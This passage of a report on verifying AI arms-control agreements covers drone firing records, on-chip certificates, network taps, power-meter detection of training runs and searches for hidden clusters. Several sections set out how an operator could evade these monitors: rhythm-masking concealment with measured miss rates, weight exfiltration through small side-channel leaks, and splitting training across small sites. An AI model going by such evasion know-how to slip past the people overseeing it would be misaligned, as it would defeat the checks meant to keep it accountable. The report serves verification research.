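A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the attack. The times also show whether the order could have caused the shot, which is possible only if the order came first, for example if the console logged it at 14:03:10 and the drone fired at 14:03:12.

Altmann later suggested that the international body wait to check a record until it no longer had military value, perhaps for months but not much longer than a year. The body could choose attacks at random or respond to suspicions, for instance after a swarm attack that would have needed an unrealistic number of operators. A drone that destroys itself when it strikes would first send its data to the console. He expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remote-controlled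 attacks. The devices still need development and testing, and he wants researchers to study systematically how well the scheme resists cheating.

The records would discourage routine violations, because a commander could not know which attacks the body would examine, but they would not protect anyone from a surprise attack meant to decide a war. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving a particular person gave a command is hard, even with video and personal codes.

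### One drone from inspection to war

A hypothetical treaty permits remotely operated drones, requires a person to approve each shot and provides for inspections every six months. On 1 March inspectors examine one drone. They trace its firing commands to the operator's console, find no AI chip in the weapon-release subsystem and compute a fingerprint of the open code. Their report is good evidence of the drone's condition on that day, but not afterwards.

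On 10 April the air force installs new software on the drone. If inspectors take fingerprints of the software only during visits, they will discover the change on 1 September, 144 days later. The air force may say it fixed a navigation fault, and the inspectors will have to examine the drone again to check. If a device on board transmitted a fingerprint every day, other governments would learn of the change by 11 April, but not what it did. The treaty could require the air force to announce each update and supply the new fingerprint in advance. Failing to announce an update would then be a violation in itself, like failing to declare a data centre.

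War breaks out on 1 July, and the visits stop. The international body still has the March report and any fingerprints it has received since. On 3 July the drone attacks a convoy. The console and the drone each hold a timestamped hash from the attack, and the air force holds the full record. If the enemy shoots the drone down on its way home, the console's copy remains and the enemy has the wreck.

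According to Kallenborn, investigators can examine a drone's wreckage for flight logs, altitude data, images and video, as well as chips and other components. If the drone apparently had no means of receiving remote commands, that would be strong evidence that it acted without a human operator. Military drones are harder to analyse than commercial ones because investigators seldom have a known copy of the software for comparison, and some of these drones encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Witness accounts and sensor data may also show that the drone reacted faster than a human operator could have.

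The following spring the international body asks for the record of the attack. If the record matches the hash and shows that the order came before the shot, the air force has good evidence that a person gave the command, whatever the April update contained. If the record is missing, the body cannot conclude that the drone chose its own target, because equipment also breaks in war. It can check whether the wreckage and the air force's other records explain the gap. Any finding would come about nine months after the attack, in time for sanctions or a prosecution but too late to protect the convoy.

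### What inspectors can measure

Fujimoto and Benz doubt that any of this can match nuclear verification, which relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check independently against an objective standard. They cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. They call the two missiles externally identical, though a summary of their paper, Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, mentions only an identical first stage. Visual inspection was not enough in either case, so inspectors distinguished the missiles by the neutrons coming from their different warhead arrangements.

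Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test that can detect harmful outcomes before they happen. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break a model down into parts that people can understand, but they cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project (2025)* notes that inspectors in data centres also have no equivalent of the enrichment level that separates power-station fuel from bomb material.

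They are right about predicting what a model will do, especially since it may behave differently in a test than in service. But most of the mechanisms above do not depend on predicting this. Whether a cable connects two subsystems is a physical fact, and two hostile experts who compute the hash of the same file will get the same result.

The weakness of these checks is that what they measure may not show whether a state has broken the rule. Neutron counts worked for the 1987 treaty because it banned a missile with a distinctive signature. A hash can show that code has changed, but not whether the new code is lawful. Finding an AI chip doesn't prove a violation either, since a legal drone may contain one. States could reduce this problem by writing rules that an inspector can check, such as a ban on any route that lets firing commands bypass an agreed checkpoint. Even then, they would be relying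 on equipment that is still mostly at the design stage, whereas the neutron detectors worked on real missiles.

Fujimoto and Benz's objection is harder to answer for command systems, because software that ranks threats for a general has no trigger to isolate. An inspector can confirm that the general must approve a strike and still not know whether the software will exaggerate a threat in a crisis.

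They also expect political resistance, and they think software will be even harder to verify than biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no formal verification regime, partly because the same research serves both medicine and weapons and a great many laboratories can do it. Governments have also become less willing to accept inspection of any kind. Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms-control agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

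Fujimoto and Benz would begin with an agreement on which model weights, code, training data and logs states must share, and with monitoring of the compute used for military AI. They suspect that compute is a better indicator of danger in military systems than in AI generally, but nobody has tested this yet. Inspectors can at least measure compute, though they would have to do so at the data centre, before the software reaches a drone.

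## Monitoring AI training at declared computing sites

Suppose a treaty requires states to declare every training run above a compute threshold, and one state declares a data centre with 10,000 AI chips. It says that a company will train a model on all of them from 1 January to 10 April, and that the site will then only run models for the company's customers. Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues published in July 2025, inspectors have to establish four things:

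- The declared run took place as described.
- The model has the properties that the treaty requires.
- The chips did no other large job on the side.
- The state has no large cluster missing from its declaration.

Inspectors can check the first three points at the data centre. The fourth concerns hidden sites and requires other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory. A state that wants to cheat will look for the point that inspectors check least well, so strong evidence on three points gives little assurance if the fourth is left unchecked.

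Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers. Each layer, if states built it fully, would cover all four points.

| Layer | Source of evidence | What inspectors must trust | Main weakness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Chips sign records of their own work | The operator's chips | Attackers can probably break existing features |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips or servers | The taps, and that little data bypasses them | Nobody can yet prove from the traffic that only the declared job ran |
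| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and separate chips repeat parts of the declared work | The meters and the separate chips | Estimates of computation are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | That some insiders will speak | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors compare staff accounts with the declaration | That staff cannot all lie convincingly | Nobody knows how many lies inspectors would catch |
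| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | The agency's own account | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expected that operators could evade the other three until researchers had made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues, though optimistic about the next few years, also rated rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable in 2025.

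Using several layers of verification reduces the chance of missing a violation. If three layers each missed a violation 30% of the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. One layer can also expose attempts to defeat another. A state that wanted to tamper with its chips would need engineers to design the flaw and staff to install it, and any of them might talk. But failures are not always unrelated, because a team small enough to keep a secret from interviewers can probably keep it from whistleblower programmes too.

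### Declaration and inventory

The state makes two declarations. The first lists its chips and their locations. Baker and colleagues consider this the less sensitive of the two, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The second describes how the state uses the chips, and covers the code, training data and model, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. The operator would therefore submit this material through technology that lets inspectors test it without copying it, although any monitoring may still reveal something to a rival.

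Next, the inspectors check the inventory. They don't need to examine all 10,000 chips. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gives the formula for a random sample:

**chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If the state has removed or altered 500 of a site's 10,000 chips, inspectors who check a random sample of 59 have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, provided every check is reliable. If it has removed or altered only 50, inspectors need to check about 600 for the same chance. Small diversions are harder to find, but they matter less to a state that needs thousands of chips for a forbidden training run.

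Tamper-evident cameras can watch the chips between inspections. Inspectors can also visit while the data centre is under construction to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities.

### Records made by the chips

The most detailed evidence about training would come from the chips, which have direct access to the code and data. This evidence would depend on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. For each job, this software would produce a certificate recording which code and data went in and which model came out. The chip would sign the certificate with a secret key that the operator cannot read.

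An operator might withhold an embarrassing certificate, so the chip would also keep a count of the certificates it has issued, in storage that the operator cannot change. If the count is 41 and the inspectors have 40 certificates, one is missing.

A related feature, Confidential Computing, would let inspectors test the model without seeing it. Both sides encrypt their material and release it only to a program they have examined beforehand. The hardware runs the program and returns a signed result, which could be as short as "pass" or "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has used an early version to run confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology organisation.

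This layer requires more trust in the operator's hardware than any other, because the chips under inspection also produce the records. An American inspector in China may have to rely on Chinese-designed chips, and a Chinese inspector in the United States on American-designed ones. Security hardware has also had serious flaws. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in products of this type made by Intel and its competitor AMD.

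Some flaws are in the silicon, so software updates cannot fix them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips, roughly the number of data-centre processors Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. On-chip records are therefore more plausible for future chips than for those already in use.

### Taps on the network

A network tap is a separate device that reads the data passing along a connection. Inspectors could add taps to an existing data centre, and both sides could examine the taps' design beforehand.

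Taps on the connections between individual chips would reveal the most, but those connections carry terabytes of data per second through proprietary hardware, which manufacturers would have to redesign. Connections between servers are easier to reach and carry around 100 gigabytes per second. That would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the taps could keep only random samples. If the data is encrypted, the operator would also have to give the checking equipment access to the keys.

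The inspectors then have to work out from these samples whether the cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. Baker and colleagues listed this as an unsolved problem.

Taps can work even if nobody trusts the chips, but only if almost all the data passes through them. MIRI examined whether inspectors could block the other routes by using enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced hardware checks in a guarded building. Its conclusion depends on accepting a small leak. At five kilobits per second, copying a fairly large model with 70 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) would take more than three years. MIRI also points out that a state cheating on a treaty loses if inspectors catch it once, which reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender loses if an attacker succeeds once.

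The estimated cost of materials is below 1% of the cluster's cost. However, the estimate comes from a three-week survey of published research, and nobody has built the system and tested it against a capable opponent.

### Re-running part of the work

During training, the company saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. These let inspectors test the declaration without trusting either the chips or the network:

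1. The operator hands over the code, the data and the checkpoints in a form that prevents copying.
2. The inspectors choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. They load the earlier checkpoint of a pair onto separate, secured chips and run the declared code on the declared data.
4. They compare the result with the later checkpoint.

If the declaration is honest, the two should nearly match. Small differences may remain because computers round numbers, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. In some training experiments, this variation was small compared with the signs of a false declaration. Running a finished model is easier to repeat, since engineers can make its calculations exactly reproducible with little overhead.

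The separate chips would belong to what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspectors supply and operate the machines, and the inspected state controls the room around them and checks everything that leaves it.

A match shows that the declared code can produce the declared result. The operator might still have constructed the records without doing the training, so inspectors need further tests. They can require the data in a verifiably random order, which makes a false record much harder to construct. They can also check whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it should have seen most recently. Researchers had tested these defences in only a few experiments by 2025, and no theory rules out an attack they have not thought of.

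### Accounting for the chips' time

Re-running samples can confirm the declared job, but it can't reveal a second job that the operator never mentioned. For that, inspectors need to know whether the declared work explains all the time that the chips were busy. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The simplest version uses electricity meters to count the hours for which chips are active and compares the total with:

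**chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak performance that a job achieves. In the example, 10,000 chips running for 100 days give 24 million chip-hours. Suppose each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, a well-run job reaches 50% utilisation, and the declared training needed 3.24 × 10²⁵ operations. The declared training then accounts for 18 million chip-hours, leaving 6 million, a quarter of the site's capacity, unexplained.

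The state may have used those hours for a secret model, or the company's engineers may have reached 37.5% utilisation instead of 50%, in which case no hours are missing. Utilisation varies from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job and the equipment, so the inspectors cannot tell which explanation is right from the total alone. Baker and colleagues suggest offering technical help so that honest operators can reach the assumed efficiency. They consider the method most suitable where states can tolerate a fairly small amount of undeclared computing. As chips multiply and training methods improve, a state will be able to hide a more capable model within the same margin of error.

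### The rhythm of training

The declared run ends on 10 April. After that, the site should only be serving customers, and inspectors need to know whether it has secretly resumed training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on the building's electricity supply could detect this. Baker also led the work on the six layers.

During large-scale training, a site's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle because thousands of chips work in step. The chips calculate at high power, then exchange results, and their power use drops by about 30% during the exchange. Each cycle takes around a second, with calculation taking up 55–80% of it. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so the drops happen at the same time across the site. A system that serves customers adds and removes requests at every step, so its power use fluctuates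 irregularly.

The beat of training can drift. An overheated chip or a congested connection may slow the work for anything from tens of seconds to hours, and a test for one fixed frequency soon loses track of it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a Viterbi tracker, a method for following a wandering signal that engineers developed for sonar and astronomers adopted in the search for gravitational waves. It analyses five minutes of readings at a time:

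1. It divides the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame it measures how far 23 frequencies, from about 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz), stand out from the typical level.
3. It searches for the path from frame to frame that follows the strongest signal, with a penalty each time the path changes frequency.
4. It reports training if the score of the best path exceeds a threshold.

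The score is:

**(total signal strength along the path − total frequency steps) ÷ number of frames**

A real training run scores highly even if its rhythm drifts, because the path can bend to follow the drift. Random fluctuations may be strong in one frame, but they rarely form a smooth path through all 36.

### The simulated data centre

No measurements from a real facility were available, so Kimpson and colleagues generated power readings with a model adapted from research on electricity grid stability. In the simulated data centre, one main job had 90% of the peak power. Several small training and fine-tuning jobs (fine-tuning adjusts an existing model) shared the rest. The main job was either a large training run or serving customers, and the tracker had to identify which. The threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of periods without a large training run.

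Across 200 simulated periods for each case, the tracker detected every unconcealed run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% once the drift reached 0.4 Hz. The tracker's detection rate came within four percentage points of the rate for a near-ideal test that used the exact characteristics of both kinds of load, information no inspector would have.

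The meter can be basic, but it must take at least two readings a second (2 Hz), each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A meter that filters out fast variations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.

Inspectors could own a meter at the building's power supply and install it outside the operator's control. Kimpson and colleagues cite two other methods that work closer to the chips. A probe around the power cables of a single processor board could distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy. The chips' own activity readings reached 98.2%, but accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. A meter at the building's supply provides less detail, but inspectors would not have to trust data from the chips.

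### What concealment costs

Kimpson and colleagues next assumed an operator who knows exactly how the detector works and tries to hide training from it. They tested eight strategies at 46 settings. In 43 of these, the tracker still detected at least 95% of five-minute periods of training. Most of the methods that hid training from the simpler tests either failed against the tracker or greatly slowed the work. One setting hid 24% of periods but made the same training take 159% longer.

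Two forms of concealment worked much better and did not slow the chips, but they made the model improve less for each unit of computation.

| | Form that hid the most | Less effective form |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute periods missed | 73% | 55% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 75% | 100% |
| Runs caught within a day | 87% | 100% |
| Extra compute for the same result | 93% | 267% |

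The range of 93–267% covers two forms of concealment, and the one with the higher overhead also hides less. A careful operator would choose the other, so the relevant overhead is 93%. It fell to 81% when the team adjusted the training settings to suit the concealment.

Even so, using 93% more compute to hide from the meter would slow a state's training. On a fixed number of chips, a 100-day run would take 193 days, giving inspectors and potential whistleblowers another three months to find it by other means.

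### Why a day is better than five minutes

A day contains 288 five-minute periods. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per period, the detector will go off about three times a day at an innocent site, so one alarm is weak evidence of a violation. If a well-hidden training run triggers it in 8% of periods, it will go off about 23 times a day. An inspector can't tell the two sites apart from a single period, but can easily do so from a full day's count of alarms.

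The team's test for whole runs keeps a cumulative score, which it multiplies each period by a factor that depends on how unusual that period would be at an innocent site. An ordinary period lowers the score slightly, while a period that only 1% of innocent ones would match multiplies it by five. Once the score exceeds 1,000, the test reports training. Inspectors can check the score as often as they like without raising the risk of a false alarm above the team's limit of 0.1% per run. Three false alarms occurred in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

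Longer observation helps only if a site with a hidden run triggers the detector more often than a site without one. For 25 of the 200 runs under the strongest concealment, the evidence did not build up on average, so this test would probably never catch them. About 26 runs were still undetected after a day, so watching for another day or week would add almost nothing. The 87% detection rate is an average across runs with different rhythms, and a state that knew which ones escaped might evade detection more often than that average implies.

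This still matters to a state that tries to exploit timing, because the meter detects most concealed runs in a day, compared with three months in the earlier six-month example. Most of the delay is then the time governments take to assess and respond.

### Limits of the power evidence

The study's main weakness is that all its power readings were synthetic. Published measurements support the simulated training, but the team designed the simulation of serving customers itself and has not checked it against real readings. Tests on a single processor could not supply the missing evidence, because one chip has no others to exchange results with and the rhythmic variation in its power use is only about 0.4% of the total. The team plans to measure real training on many chips but doesn't yet have the equipment.

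The estimated overhead of concealment also comes from a small model, which the team trained on one processor. It has 30 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of the 70 billion in the model that MIRI considered. Nobody knows whether hiding the training of a leading model would add more or less overhead, or whether an untested strategy would reduce it.

The detector also responds to rhythms that do not come from training. Kimpson and colleagues tested five loads that do not train a model, including an ordinary program with a similar cycle, customer requests arriving in regular waves and a chip's own power controller. Even decision rules that examined more features than the tracker did classified each of the five as training at least 97% of the time. Processing a large batch of documents overnight could also look like training. Inspectors could list the rhythms that other work produces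 at each site, but they would need access to the equipment.

A treaty may also permit small training runs at the site, and their power use has a rhythm too. To identify a forbidden run among them, inspectors would need to know how much computation each one performed. Related work by the same team found that power use gives only a loose bound on that amount when the operator is trying to deceive. The meter is therefore most useful at a site that has declared no training. During the declared run from January to April, it would mostly confirm that training was taking place.

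### When the records and the declaration disagree

Suppose the meter indicates training on 20 May. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous evidence in stages: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks on a particular part of the site, a temporary halt to the cluster and, finally, partial penalties.

The operator might reply that it was processing a large archive for a customer. The inspectors can test this by running part of that job on similar chips and comparing its power pattern with the meter's record. They can also examine the network samples from 20 May, if the operator still has them. To protect customers' privacy, Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could store such data for only a few days unless a discrepancy appears. A few days is long enough if the alarm comes within a day and triggers an order to preserve the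 records. If governments first spend a month deciding whether to take the alarm seriously, the best evidence may be gone.

Staff are another source of evidence. The published lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and omit many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Inspectors could show employees the parts of the declaration that concern their own work and ask whether they are correct. If every relevant employee regularly visits the inspectors' office for the same length of time, the operator cannot tell who has reported something. Staff will become a weaker source of evidence if AI systems take over more of the engineering, because fewer people will know what the chips are doing.

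The inspectors may also have to establish who is responsible for a violation. A customer could have trained the model without telling the company that owns the chips, or the government could have ordered it. Baker and colleagues would require owners and governments to report violations they discover. Owners and governments should usually notice a violation before a foreign inspector does, so a failure to report it would suggest they were involved.

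A temporary halt is the most useful of these steps against a state that is trying to delay. It stops the suspected training while the two sides argue, so the model gets no closer to completion during a slow assessment. It also hurts an innocent operator, who may lose days of business because a regular pattern of customer requests was mistaken for training. States would have to agree in advance how much evidence justifies a halt and who pays if the alarm was false. If the operator refuses to stop or to explain, the treaty can treat the refusal as a violation, whatever the chips were doing.

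## Finding undeclared computing sites and secret research

A meter can expose most concealed training at a declared data centre within a day, but not at a cluster the state didn't declare. Other governments have to find that cluster first. They can track chips from the factory, look for the building and its power supply, or hear about the project from an insider.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any set of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under a control regime, meaning monitoring that can detect and stop violations. They divide the work into three sub-problems:

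- preventing escape, which means keeping chips at monitored sites from doing forbidden work
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, which means making sure that new chips go to monitored sites
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that a state has kept out of the regime

A review of eight proposals for AI agreements found that they concentrate on preventing escape. But progress on one sub-problem can make another easier. If inspectors recorded every new chip from the day an agreement took effect, they would only have to search for chips made earlier, and no state could add to a hidden stock. A state that intended to cheat would therefore do best to hide chips before it signed.

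### Following the chips

New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter. Inspectors could record each chip at the plant and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret plant for leading AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex.

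Scher and Thiergart give another reason to track chips instead of data centres. When they wrote in 2024, AI accounted for less than a fifth of the electricity that data centres used, and some data centres ran governments' classified networks. Inspectors who searched every data centre would alarm many governments and find few AI chips.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Using Epoch AI's estimates, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total at 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to an owner. They attribute 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

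These figures probably count computing capacity rather than physical chips. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. According to its *FAQ*, the group divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million. Its *Changelog* for April 2026 puts one million H100-equivalents at about 5% of the world total, which implies a total of around 20 million.

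The same entry shows why untraced chips are not necessarily hidden. Epoch had failed to subtract all of Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" owners category, making it about a million H100-equivalents too large. Correcting the error removed as much apparently untraced capacity as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain after a thorough search.

A chip with a known owner may also be hidden, because knowing who owns it does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and most leading developers do not own the chips they train on. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the world's advanced chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that even a perfectly analysed site may have unknown users. A government could borrow some of a well-known company's chips for a secret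 project even if the owner of every chip were known.

Sales and customs records can show that chips have been diverted. Each shipment between two countries should appear in the records of both, but China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with smuggling and estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

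This evidence is slow and imprecise. Epoch published the Malaysian comparison on 17 September 2026, more than eight months after the last of the shipments, and customs totals do not identify the building that received the servers. The estimate of smuggled chips has a range 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000. Governments that exchanged records every month could notice a discrepancy sooner, but they would still have to find the chips.

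### What a satellite can pick out

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment is often the most distinctive part of a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes.

| Capacity | Power | Cooling equipment | How easily it blends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual on a building of this size |
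| 1,000 H100-equivalents | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment |
| 100 H100-equivalents | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | The whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore a reason to look closer.

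The limit of about 10 MW comes from a single test. An open-source classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it. Those four had capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so the test did not cover sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better, unpublished methods.

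The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that ordinary satellite photographs are useful for following construction at a known location, but poorly suited to finding even a very large data centre from scratch, because the buildings vary and many look generic. This is compatible with Clymer's detection rate, since recognising data centres in a sample is easier than searching a country. The detection rate also does not measure how often other buildings would be wrongly flagged. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of 50,000 large industrial buildings, analysts would have 500 false leads to check.

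Analysts can learn more from a site during construction than once it is running, when its exterior changes much less. They can watch a contractor clear the ground, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and install the cooling and substations. At the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that workers had not finished the foundations. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) similarly concludes that outsiders can best detect seabed sites during building and maintenance, and that work completed before monitoring begins may leave no distinguishing sign.

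A state that starts building after it signs therefore gives its rivals more time. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists, though the fastest builds take only a few months. If the state in the earlier six-month example first had to spend 18 months on a new site, its rivals would have two years to detect the project and respond. If the site was ready before the agreement took effect, they would have only six months.

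### Power use

A computing site may also stand out in an electricity company's records because it draws nearly the same power day and night, while offices and shops use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The records can narrow a search, but only if the electricity company hands them over, and a state can avoid appearing in them by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output in the tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

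*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) gives a more favorable assessment of energy monitoring. It calls infrared imaging particularly promising because AI chips give off so much heat, and suggests looking for discrepancies between energy use and reported activity, as economists have done to question China's growth figures. However, a 10 MW site is far too small to show up in national totals. Infrared images, like ordinary ones, may also fail to distinguish a computing site from a factory of similar size, which may be just as hot.

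Power records and photographs are more useful together, since a building that looks like a warehouse may draw far more electricity than a warehouse would. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that other governments cannot rule out that a state actively hiding its sites has one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal, but they stress that little research exists on this.

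### Informants and whistleblowers

For now, every secret project needs people to buy, install and run its equipment. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) judges whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find covert projects. Intelligence agencies could watch for unusual chip rentals and hiring, recruit informants and intercept messages. They would learn little from the training itself, because the chips exchange results inside the site. Sensors that detect vibration or noise have to be near the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

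Arms control has relied on states' own intelligence before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, notes that states gave the IAEA satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. The draft would have the United States and China each run their own verification effort alongside the treaty's technical body. It also includes a rule from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that bars each party from interfering with the other's national technical means of verification.

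*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that informants will matter more as AI improves, because AI will make technical intelligence cheap, flood analysts with disinformation, and possibly undermine the security of electronic communications. But it warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where case officers will operate, which would make informants harder to meet.

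A whistleblower has to know whom to tell and believe that telling them is worth the risk. Scher proposes secure, anonymous channels, financial rewards and asylum that extends to the whistleblower's family. He models the rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which offers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. That programme mostly concerns companies, though, and an engineer who exposes a military secret risks far more than losing a job. A tip may also arrive while the project is still being planned or after the model is finished, so nobody can promise that whistleblowers will expose a violation within a set time.

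A tip also needs checking. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site it suspects, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no party has ever demanded one.

### Why hidden capacity becomes the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the other controls as developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute. Inspectors at a monitored site watch each chip individually, so a drop in the compute needed for a violation does not by itself weaken their checks. If inspectors lose confidence in those checks, they can have the whole site switched off. Tracking new chips also works one chip at a time. A secret factory might eventually produce simpler chips, but it would still be larger than the computing site it supplied.

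A hidden computing site gets harder to find as it shrinks. It needs fewer staff, less power and less specialized cooling, and the number of legitimate buildings that resemble it rises from hundreds to millions.

Suppose a violation needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today and the length of the training run stays fixed. The time until 10,000 are enough is:

**years = log(100,000 ÷ 10,000) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)**

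| Yearly efficiency gain | Source of the rate | Years until 10,000 suffice | Years until 1,000 suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | Epoch AI | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 60 times | MIRI's Technical Governance Team | 0.6 | 1.1 |

At the lowest rate, it would take about 25 months before a violation that now needs a conspicuous site could fit into one that satellites could barely detect. At the highest rate, that change would take less than seven months, which is shorter than most arms-control negotiations.

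The rates differ partly because researchers count different things as efficiency. Scher and Thiergart take the threefold rate from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, who studied pre-training, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. MIRI's much higher figure is for the cost of catching up with an existing model. That cost may fall much faster than advances in pre-training alone would suggest, because a developer catching up can also gain from better data, better fine-tuning and the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI's figure lies between the two.

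A cheating state may well be catching up, so the higher rates are relevant to it. But all three rates come from a period when companies were racing one another and publishing some of their methods. If an agreement stopped the race, the state would have fewer new ideas to borrow and fewer stronger models to copy.

A state could also use fewer chips by training for longer, but waiting can be better. A run designed to take 100 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents would take 1,000 days, or 2.7 years, on 10,000. At the threefold rate, the state would finish sooner by waiting 2.1 years and then training on the 10,000 for 100 days. It would also run the chips for a tenth of the time, giving its rivals less chance to notice heat or power use.

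Better chips would shrink the visible site even faster. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in computation per watt of about 1.6 times a year. Combined with the threefold rate, that would take a site from 100 MW to 10 MW in about 1.5 years instead of 2.1. The state would need new chips to do this, so effective tracking of chip production would prevent the extra reduction.

### Training spread over many small sites

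A state may not have to wait for efficiency gains if it can split a large training run among several sites. In distributed training, each site works on part of the data and exchanges results with the others. Google trained its early Gemini models across more than one data centre. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide a site that size. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a government determined to cheat could afford that.

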